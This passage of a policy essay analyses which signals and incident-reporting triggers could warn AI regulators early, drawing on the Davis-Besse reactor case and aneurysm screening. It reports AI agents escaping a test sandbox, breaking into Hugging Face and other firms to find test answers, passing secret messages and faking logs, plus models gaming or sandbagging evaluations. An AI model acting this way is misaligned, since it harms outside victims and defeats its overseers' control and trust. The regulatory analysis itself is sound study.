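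Staff saw cruder signs too. They had seldom cleaned acid deposits off the building's air coolers before 1998, but did so 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters in the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but by May 1999 staff were changing them every other day. The filters contained rust. In April 2000, staff photographed red-brown deposits on the lid itself, and a company official said he had shown the pictures to one of NRC's resident inspectors. The inspector did not remember them, and told GAO he would not have thought them significant.

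FirstEnergy mostly treated the symptoms. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes how the plant moved the points where its monitors sampled the air, installed extra air filters and bypassed a cartridge that kept clogging. Moving the sampling points reduced filter changes but may have made leaks harder to detect. An operator can ruin a signal this way without meaning to deceive anyone.

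The new oversight process made the signs less visible to NRC. NRC's inspection reports could now include only issues of more than minor significance, so they no longer mentioned the leakage, which was below the limit. Davis-Besse also had a reputation as a good performer, so it received less attention than troubled plants nearby. The NRC task force concluded that each symptom revealed little by itself and that nobody had put them together.

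### The deferred inspection

NRC had one more chance to find the damage. In the spring of 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid. NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why the reactors were safe without an inspection. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its reactor shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

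By late 2001, all six other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer had cracked tubes. NRC staff had concluded in September that Davis-Besse failed four of the five safety principles they were applying, and the agency drafted an order to shut it down. But NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the reactor down and inspecting it.

At the end of November, FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if necessary, and shut down by 16 February. NRC accepted within days, although one of its officials called the measures "window dressing". GAO found that NRC had no specific guidance for deciding on a shutdown and no record of how the offer satisfied the safety principles. NRC estimated that the cracks added a 1 in 18,500 chance of core damage per year. That is more than five times the largest increase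 allowed under its guidance for permanent licence changes, though this delay was only seven weeks.

The reason NRC agreed remains disputed. Its inspector general concluded that NRC did so largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reports that the inspector general also found officials had "strong justification" for ordering an early shutdown. In a letter that NRC (2003) released, the commissioners dismissed much of the inspector general's report as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO found nothing in the records to settle the question.

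Some of the information NRC relied on was also false. NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) records that FirstEnergy's nuclear company agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled NRC while arguing for the delay. The two-year closure that followed the discovery had already cost it about $640 million.

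### What changed afterwards

The NRC ordered plants with vulnerable reactors to inspect their lids for cracks, which gave an earlier signal than waiting for leaks. In 2010, one of these inspections found new cracks at Davis-Besse before they could cause similar damage. The NRC also set up a central office to collect reports of problems from other reactors, including foreign ones.

A harder change was to assess safety culture, meaning whether a plant's managers and staff give safety problems the attention they deserve. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) describes this as a possible source of earlier warnings. Some in the industry objected that it would make oversight subjective again, a fair concern because safety culture is so hard to measure. But the objective indicators showed few problems. Between 2001 and 2005, only 156 of more than 30,000 indicator reports were outside green,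 while inspectors made over 4,000 findings, nearly all of them minor.

In March 2026, the NRC decided to cut routine inspection hours by 38% (*Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*), from 2,018 a year to 1,245 (Nuclear News, *NRC adopts ROP updates*, 2026). *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) justifies the cut partly by citing a 60% drop since 2000 in the yearly number of events that could have led to an accident. Emergency shutdowns have also roughly halved.

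That is reasonable evidence, since a reactor shuts down in an emergency whether or not an inspector is there. The fall in serious inspection findings, which King also cites, is weaker evidence because the NRC had changed some of the thresholds. It will become weaker still, because inspectors who spend less time looking will probably find less.

### Five criteria

NRC had sensible criteria for choosing its indicators. They included objective measurement, a valid link to performance, and enough time to correct a problem before it became dangerous. Leakage was easy to report as a number, but as a warning of corrosion it failed the other two. A regulator choosing signals for AI can apply a similar list:

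- **The signal moves before the harm.** Cracks appear before leaks, and leaks before corrosion. A bank's capital, by contrast, often falls only after its loans have gone bad.
- **It is hard to game.** The people being measured should not be able to improve the reading without reducing the danger.
- **Testers measure it the same way each time.** Otherwise a change in method can look like a change in risk. Even a standard measurement can be noisy, as PSA tests are.
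- **The regulator can get it.** A signal that only the company sees is available only when the company chooses to share it, unless the law requires disclosure.
- **Evidence links it to the harm.** A precise measurement of the wrong thing can be worse than none, because it reassures people.

None of the main candidate signals for frontier AI meets all five criteria. Incident reports mostly arrive after something has gone wrong, so the signals below are ones a regulator could observe earlier.

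### Training compute

The EU sets its threshold for training compute at 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, used the same figure for its reporting rule.

The developer holds the data on training compute and can estimate the total before training starts, so compute can give months of warning before a release, earlier than any other signal on this list. A very large training run is also fairly hard to hide because it needs a great many chips and a lot of electricity.

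But a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take fewer than 10²⁵ after about three years and four months. As budgets grow, more ordinary models also cross the threshold. The regulator then misses some dangerous models and spends its time on harmless ones.

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training. SB 53 counts later rounds of training towards its training compute total, but one of the most effective techniques, letting a finished model use more computation while it works on an answer, doesn't add to training compute.

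Compute also doesn't measure what a model can do in a particular field. Two models with the same total may differ greatly in how much information about pathogens they can provide. Compute is therefore a poor reason to restrict a model, though it is a good way to decide which models need testing. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds of this general kind imperfect but often necessary, and advise policymakers to start from what they want the threshold to achieve.

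### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests directly for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into a computer network. Developers run most of these tests, and government institutes run some where companies give them access. The results usually arrive between the end of training and release, a period that may last only a few weeks. If the developer already uses the model internally, that can be too late unless testing starts during training.

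Tests become less informative when models become too good for them. For example, after two OpenAI tools passed AISI's hardest hacking test, the test could not show how much further their abilities went. A regulator can still use such a test to clear weak models that fail it, but to track the strongest models, it needs a harder test ready before any model passes the current one.

Scores can also be too low because of weak elicitation, which happens when testers give the model poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 10% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will report 10%, but an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The second figure better reflects the threat, so a threshold should specify the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget as well as the score.

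Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, or covertly underperform. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can inflate their scores. They also describe capabilities as "jagged", with models failing at some simple tasks while doing well at hard ones. A low score in one area is therefore weak evidence of safety in another.

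Developers who test their own models have the best access and usually know the models best. But they also choose the tests, decide how much effort to put into them, and lose money if the result delays a release. Davis-Besse shows how self-assessment can fail even without an obvious lie. In 2000, the plant's own auditors praised the staff's persistence in cleaning acid off the reactor lid, although the staff had left some of it there. The NRC task force found that the auditors had relied on paperwork and had not looked at the lid or at videos of it.

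An AI regulator that reads only a company's summary is in much the same position as those auditors. It could rerun a sample of the company's tests, chosen without notice, and ask for the full records of the rest. Outside testers often have less time and weaker access than the developer, so a lower score from them doesn't refute a higher one from the company. For safety purposes, the regulator should normally use the higher score, after checking that the model didn't cheat.

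### Human uplift trials

An uplift trial measures whether AI helps people do something dangerous. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with an AI model or with ordinary resources such as a search engine, and compare how well they do. The trial is more closely linked to harm than any other test before release, because it measures what a person can achieve with the model. The developer or research institute that runs the trial holds the data.

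These trials are slow and need many people. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task unaided and AI raises that to 10%. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 50 in each, they would expect two or three successes without AI and five with it, a gap that chance could easily produce. A small trial could therefore find no significant effect even if AI doubled the risk.

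Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they give them harmless tasks that require similar skills. The volunteers may be less determined than a real attacker, or worse at using AI. By the time a trial ends, the developer may have released a stronger model.

A regulator that waits for a positive trial will probably act late. It makes more sense to require safeguards based on quicker tests, and let a company use a large, well-run trial to argue for relaxing those safeguards.

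### The share of AI research that AI does

Tracking the share of AI research that AI does would ideally give regulators warning before progress speeds up. Only developers can measure that share, and they have no standard way to do so. A company could count lines of code, hours of staff time saved or experiments that AI designed, and get a very different answer each time. It could also lower the figure by having an employee approve work that AI had done.

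A high share of research work done by AI doesn't necessarily mean fast progress. If AI did its part instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast with AI doing half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. The last few percentage points matter far more than all the earlier ones, and a rough estimate is least reliable there.

A regulator would do better to ask which work still requires people, and how long the same project takes with and without AI. Trends in the length of tasks AI can complete also help, but they come from tests and so have the same weaknesses as other evaluations.

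### Safeguard tests and weight security

Capability tests measure how dangerous a model could be, while safeguard tests measure how well the developer prevents misuse. In a typical safeguard test, skilled testers try to make the model give help it is supposed to refuse, and record how often they succeed or how long it takes. The developer holds most of the results. These results can provide a warning before release, but once the model is public, someone may exploit a new weakness within hours of finding it.

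If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer's ability to notice and ban that person may matter more than the filter. When testers fail to get past a filter, that proves only that those testers didn't find a way in. Filters offer no protection once someone has the model's weights.

The security of a model's weights is a separate signal. The developer knows who can access the weights, how it stores them and whether hired attackers have reached them. A regulator could require an outside security test before a developer trains a model that might need strong protection, which would give the regulator a long lead time. Counting thefts is much less useful, because a developer that reports none may have excellent security or may be bad at detecting them.

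Neither signal means much without a capability result. Poor security around a weak model does little harm, and security that was adequate last year may not be enough for a much stronger model. The trigger should therefore fire when a model's capability means it needs more protection than the developer has shown it can provide.

### How the signals compare

| Signal | Who holds the data | How far ahead of harm | Main weakness | Best use |
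|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer | Months before release | Dates quickly; weak link to particular harms | Deciding which models to test |
| Capability evaluations | Developer; sometimes government institutes | Weeks before release; little or none for internal use | Saturation and weak elicitation | Main trigger for safeguards |
| Human uplift trials | Whoever runs the trial | Often too slow for the model tested | Small samples and substitute tasks | Deciding whether to relax safeguards |
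| AI's share of AI research | Developer | Possibly months, but unproven | No standard measure | Prompting closer questions |
| Safeguard tests | Developer; sometimes outside testers | Weeks before release; hours once someone finds a new weakness | Depend on the testers' skill | Conditions for release |
| Weight security | Developer; security auditors | Months, if tested before training | Undetected theft looks like good security | Conditions for training and storage |

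### Combining them

Using several signals catches more dangers but also produces more false alarms. Take six imaginary signals. At each check, every one has a 5% chance of firing when there is no danger and a 50% chance of firing when there is. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows:

| Rule | False alarms per check | Real dangers caught per check |
|---|---|---|
| One signal used alone | 5% | 50% |
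| Any one of the six fires | 26% | 98% |
| At least two of the six fire | 3% | 89% |

With four checks a year, a regulator that acts on any one signal would have at least one false alarm in about 71% of years without danger. Companies and ministers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. If the regulator waits for two signals, the share of such years with a false alarm falls to about 12%, and it still detects far more real dangers than it would by monitoring only one signal.

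Capability evaluations, uplift trials and safeguard tests are not fully independent signals. They all depend on getting a model to show what it can do, so the same mistake could make all three understate the risk. A second signal is worth more when it comes from a different kind of evidence, such as compute records or a security audit.

Counting how many signals have crossed their thresholds also ignores near misses. At Davis-Besse, leakage had more than doubled, the filters were clogging with rust and the air coolers needed constant cleaning, yet there were no official warnings. A regulator can avoid this by having someone review all the readings together, including those below their thresholds, and look for changes with a common explanation.

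How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how disruptive the response to each one is. GAO found that 79 of 103 American reactors had received extra oversight between 2001 and 2005, usually little more than an additional inspection. Alarms that frequent were tolerable, but would not have been if each had shut down a reactor. An AI regulator could likewise let any single signal prompt further testing, and normally require a second, different kind of evidence before it restricts a model. A confirmed theft of weights should be an exception, because its meaning is already clear and waiting for a second signal would give the thieves more time.

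## Writing triggers for incidents and near misses

A regulator can't schedule a check for an event like a theft of weights the way it schedules a test. Someone has to notice the event, decide whether it meets a written definition, and tell the regulator before a deadline. The definition acts as the threshold, and the response time includes the time the company takes to notice and report the event.

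The first person to notice a problem with an AI system usually works for the developer, which has little reason to publicise it. If the definition of an incident requires harm, the regulator will therefore hear of a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, only when the company volunteers it.

### What the law counts as an incident

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

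- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

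A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The first three categories require harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer has no duty to report the theft, even though it may already have put the model beyond anyone's control. A 24-hour deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the incident already fits one of the four categories.

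An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report more incidents. A press release from its author, Scott Wiener, on the California State Senate website gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples. A later amendment limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York and Illinois copied the final definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

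The EU defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers only events that have already happened, though a breach of rights need not injure anyone. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

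The European Commission's text of *Article 73* gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first, and the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving it.

Article 73 covers only "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Because the EU has postponed its main requirements for these systems, the reporting duty may rarely apply before December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office under a separate provision, Article 55, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance.

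### Eight criteria and ten incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote their own criteria for sorting incidents by the international response each needs, and tried them on ten cases. "Escalate" means that countries should coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary, though a national regulator might still act.

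They started from 27 possible considerations and kept those that recur in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. An assessor works through the resulting criteria in order:

1. **Causation.** Did AI contribute to the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control? If so, the case escalates whether or not anyone has come to harm.
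4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that others share?

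Five of the ten cases came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

| Incident | Outcome | What mattered |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Pattern, then severity |
| An AI agent platform left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
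| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Pattern, then severity |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
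| Russian military intelligence funded an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI played a clear part. Some other results are less convincing. The ricin case never reached the weapons criterion because the causation question comes first, and AI's role is often unknown in the first days. The espionage case escalated immediately, although misuse by hackers doesn't clearly meet any of the three conditions in the third criterion.

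Another problem is that the severity scale has no rule for adding categories together. The Grok images and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. Both cases escalated because Gomez and colleagues judged the combined harm to be severe, so another assessor could reasonably have stopped at "alert".

This was a desk exercise in which a team tested its own framework, so it is weak evidence that the criteria work. Nobody outside the team assessed the cases, and there was no independent answer to compare the results with. America's nuclear regulator, by contrast, had earlier ratings of 17 plants to check its indicators against when it tried them out. The ten cases were also prominent, so the exercise doesn't measure how often the criteria would raise a false alarm over the minor incidents that make up most reports. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the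 small sample and the role of judgement, and want outsiders to repeat the exercise.

### Four faults and some borrowed remedies

The comparison with existing law holds up better, because anyone can check it against the statutes. Gomez and colleagues identify four faults.

Waiting for confirmed harm fails when the person who knows about the danger can't observe the damage. A developer may know that its weights were stolen without ever learning what the thief did with them. Gomez and colleagues cite SB 53's rule on stolen weights as an example. They quote the whistleblower version in California Labor Code section 1107, which also counts property damage; the reporting duty is narrower.

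The International Health Regulations include a short list of diseases that countries must always report. A single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza is enough. Reporting is automatic, but the WHO decides whether to declare an emergency. Gomez and colleagues would reserve automatic triggers for AI events where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. Such triggers are harder to define for AI than for smallpox, which a laboratory can confirm, because experts still disagree about what counts as losing control of a model.

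**Judging incidents one at a time** hides harm that builds up. Grok's users made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. One image might rate level 2 or 3, but millions of them together are more serious. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers IT failures at financial firms, requires firms to add up related incidents with the same root cause. Suppose one software fault causes three outages at a bank, each affecting a different 4% of customers. No single outage reaches DORA's threshold of 10% of customers, but together they affect 12%.

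This is harder for AI because the related incidents may happen at competing companies. Somebody has to receive reports from all of them and use the same categories for each.

**Thresholds that nobody can test** are a problem in the EU's definition. To know whether it has infringed an obligation that protects fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every such obligation and work out what a breach would look like in its own data. SB 53's figures are easy to test but extremely high. DORA's thresholds are lower, and a company can check them within a day or so. They include 100,000 clients affected, 24 hours of disruption, effects in two member states or €100,000 in losses. An AI regulator would need different numbers.

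Triggers written for single events work poorly for continuing harm. OpenAI estimated, for example, that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That situation has no start date, so an alert triggered by its existence would never end, and without an alert nobody would escalate it.

Banks accept that some fraud will always occur and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI by agreeing on categories of harm, measuring them continuously, and acting on abnormal changes. Developers currently publish occasional studies with incompatible categories, so nobody has a baseline yet. One such study, by Anthropic, found that conversations with a serious potential to disempower the user were rare but had become more common over a year, which is the sort of trend a tolerance should detect.

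The regulator needs a ceiling on the number of people at risk as well as a limit on the rate, because a limit on the rate alone would miss some of the harm. If ChatGPT's users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%, another 500,000 people would be at risk, but the rate would still be within its limit. Setting the baseline from current figures also assumes that the current level is acceptable, which it may not be.

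### The July 2026 incident

The intrusion at Hugging Face began with an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The first action that Hugging Face could later recover happened on 9 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

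Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. A week later, it said they had also used accounts on four other services. *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies Modal Labs, a cloud company, as another victim. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no dates.

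It is still unclear how quickly OpenAI noticed the activity. The company says its security team discovered it internally. A letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took a week to notice. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a review in late August, but it covered only 26 June to 13 July. They had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company handled the incident.

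Governments responded, but mostly with demands for information:

- On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).
- The states also told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the hack, and Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.
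- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating in September and had issued a subpoena by early October, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.
- In November Bonta sued, alleging that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)).

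OpenAI imposed the quickest restriction on itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### What each rule would have done

Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could apply. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, whereas this one was designed to elicit hacking.

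When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's review later found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That makes deception easier to argue than when Snow spoke. But the incident must also show materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. They object that such conditions shouldn't decide whether a company has to file a report, because officials often need the report to find out whether the conditions are met.

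Even with a duty to report, the state might not have learned anything sooner. If OpenAI noticed the incident around 16 July, its 15-day deadline would have fallen at the end of the month, ten days after it told the public. The form requires little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description.

A reporting rule that required more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage would have produced no report, even if the agents had broken into 100 companies and cost each of them $9 million. Such a rule triggers only once a disaster has happened, so it suits decisions about compensation better than early warning.

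The criteria from Gomez and colleagues give a more useful answer. They were written before the incident, which makes it a fairer test of them than the original ten cases, though applying them still takes judgement. AI clearly caused the intrusion and no exclusion applies, so the outcome depends on whether OpenAI lost control. Its agents went where it had tried to stop them going, which is a loss of control in the ordinary sense, and on that reading the case escalates. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which there is no clear way to regain control, and the incident does not meet it. On that reading, the outcome is "alert", because the harm is well short of level 4 but the incident counts as a near miss, given that other developers run similar tests.

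| Rule | Result for the July incident |
|---|---|
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No report |
| SB 53 as a whole | No report, according to the state; arguable under the deception category |
| EU Article 73 | No report, because it covers only high-risk systems on the market |
| EU Article 55 | Unclear; depends on whether the harm to property or rights was serious enough |
| Gomez and colleagues | Escalate or alert, depending on the meaning of "loss of control" |

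### Wording a trigger that does not wait for harm

OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The emergency office's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a sensible aim, but a regulator can achieve it by naming a few specific events instead of requiring mass harm. A developer might have to notify the authority within three days of discovering that:

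- someone has copied or taken a frontier model's weights without permission;
- a model has acted outside the environment its developer confined it to;
- a model has entered another organisation's systems without that organisation's consent;
- a model has given someone substantial help towards a weapon of mass destruction.

An engineer can usually establish the first three without settling whether a model was deceptive or how much catastrophic risk has increased. The fourth needs an expert, and the regulator would have to define in advance what counts as substantial help. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the July incident, and probably what it detected in May, if that included an escape.

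The rule needs a narrow exception for tests. KQED describes an experiment in April in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, then built a route to the wider internet. The exception should cover the breakout and the message, which the researcher had asked for, but not the route to the internet.

Three days is too short for a full investigation, so the first notice should be brief and a detailed account should follow. Arnold and Llerena recommend this where fast reporting would interfere with fixing the problem, and Article 73 already allows it. They also suggest requiring short reports for a wide range of events and keeping the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

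The regulator shouldn't rely only on the developer to notice incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's reporting page, also accepts reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one on 16 July. But SB 53 requires officials to review only developers' reports and lets them ignore the rest. Officials should have to review victims' reports too, since in this case the victim went public first.

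Regulators also need to keep near misses in a common file. After July, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had entered outside organisations' systems without permission, and Reuters linked OpenAI agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. Each might seem minor alone, but under a rule on patterns of incidents, like DORA's, an official would ask whether they share a cause.

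Companies may respond to these triggers by looking less hard for incidents. OpenAI published more than the law required and now faces a lawsuit, while a developer that never detects an escape has nothing to report. Aviation reduces this problem by investigating near misses without assigning blame. An AI regulator could promise not to penalise a company for what it reports promptly and honestly, while imposing heavy penalties for concealment. The promise shouldn't cover negligence that caused the incident, or a company could avoid responsibility for a preventable breach by reporting it on time.

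## Setting the threshold and how often to check

A regulator that has chosen a signal must decide what reading should trigger action and how often to check. Doctors have worked out both for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery to the lower body. The bulge usually causes no symptoms, but an ultrasound scan can measure its width. If it bursts, about four in five patients die. Surgeons can repair it before it bursts, but some patients die from the operation.

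### Why surgeons wait until 5.5 centimetres

Two large trials compared early repair of small aneurysms with regular scans. The UK Small Aneurysm Trial followed 1,090 patients whose aneurysms measured 4.0 to 5.5 cm. *Mortality results for randomised controlled trial of early elective surgery* (1998) reports that 5.8% of patients in the early-surgery group died within 30 days of the operation, so that group did worse at first. Death rates after two, four and six years did not differ significantly between the two groups.

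In the American ADAM trial, reported in *Immediate repair compared with surveillance of small abdominal aortic aneurysms* (2002), surgery was safer, with an operative death rate of 2.7%, but early repair still brought no gain. Among 1,136 patients, the risk of death was 21% higher with immediate repair, a difference that could be due to chance. Aneurysms burst in 11 of the 567 monitored patients, and seven of them died. By the end of the trial, 62% of the monitored group had needed a repair anyway.

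*Surgery for small asymptomatic abdominal aortic aneurysms* combines these trials with two smaller ones of endovascular repair, in which surgeons work through the blood vessels instead of opening the abdomen. Among the 3,314 patients, those under surveillance did better early on, but long-term survival did not differ significantly.

The trials show that waiting until an abdominal aortic aneurysm reaches 5.5 cm is about as safe as operating sooner, but they can't show that 5.5 cm is the best point to stop waiting. Oliver-Williams, Sweeting and colleagues (2019), in *Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance*, explain that nobody ran a trial of waiting between 5.5 and 6.5 cm because surgeons were not neutral about the answer. They also doubt that the risk suddenly becomes acute at 5.5 cm. AI regulators will have the same gap in their evidence, since nobody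 should deliberately let a hazard pass its suspected limit to find out where the limit is.

### How often to scan

Thompson, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the growth and rupture rates*, worked out scan intervals from the records of 15,475 patients in 18 studies, a project known as RESCAN. They first asked a focus group of patients how much risk was acceptable between two scans. Everyone accepted a 10% chance of the aneurysm reaching 5.5 cm before the next scan and a 1% chance of rupture. Some would have accepted more, but nobody would accept a 5% chance of rupture.

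The patients tolerated the 10% chance of crossing the 5.5 cm threshold because they trusted the margin between it and the limit. They knew that crossing the threshold leads to an appointment with a surgeon and isn't itself an emergency, and they said they would otherwise have wanted a much lower figure.

For each starting width, Thompson and colleagues estimated how long it would take for 10% of patients to reach 5.5 cm and for 1% to have a rupture. The shorter of the two times is the longest acceptable interval between checks.

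| Width now | Men: 10% reach 5.5 cm | Men: 1% rupture | Women: 10% reach 5.5 cm | Women: 1% rupture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 cm | 7.4 years | 8.5 years | 6.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 3.5 cm | 5.0 years | 5.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 4.0 cm | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 4.5 cm | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 5.0 cm | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.7 years |

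An interval based on average growth would be far too long. In men, a 5.0 cm aneurysm grows by about 3.6 mm a year, so on average it takes nearly 17 months to reach 5.5 cm. But one in ten reaches that size within about eight months.

The interval between scans also has to shorten as the aneurysm widens, because a wider aneurysm is closer to the threshold and grows faster. For men, Thompson and colleagues consider an interval of several years acceptable up to 4.0 cm, about a year from 4.0 to 4.9 cm, and six months from 5.0 to 5.4 cm.

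These are averages across studies that differed a good deal. In a new programme, the estimate of 0.7 years for a man with a 5.0 cm aneurysm could plausibly be from 0.4 to 1.2 years. A regulator without its own record should start near the short end of such a range and lengthen the interval as evidence comes in.

British screening programmes scan more often than the RESCAN rule requires. They scan men every year if the aneurysm is below 4.5 cm and every three months if it is 4.5 to 5.4 cm (*UK AAA screening programmes*, 2025). Among 18,652 men under surveillance in England, Oliver-Williams and colleagues found 31 ruptures, 29 of them fatal. They estimate that 0.4% of men have a rupture before referral to a surgeon.

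Some of those scans probably add little. Men with aneurysms below 4.5 cm had a rupture risk of only 0.03% a year. Thompson and colleagues estimate that scanning them every two years would save £2.57 for each man invited to screening. The saving is small, but a regulator with few skilled testers would do better to assign them to the models closest to the threshold.

### Why women need a different rule

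Aneurysms grow at about the same rate in women as in men, but at any given width they are roughly four times as likely to burst in women. For women with aneurysms below 5.0 cm, the rupture rule therefore sets the interval between checks, which is at most half as long as a man's. A woman with a 4.0 cm aneurysm has a higher estimated rupture rate (7.9 per 1,000 a year) than a man with a 5.0 cm one (6.4).

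Women's aneurysms reach 5.5 cm no sooner than men's, but the width limit is lower for women. A programme that tracked only growth towards 5.5 cm would therefore miss the difference.

European and American surgical societies now recommend repair at 5.0 cm for women, although *Ruptured AAA* notes that the evidence is weaker because the trials included few women. The RESCAN estimates for women are based on only 50 ruptures.

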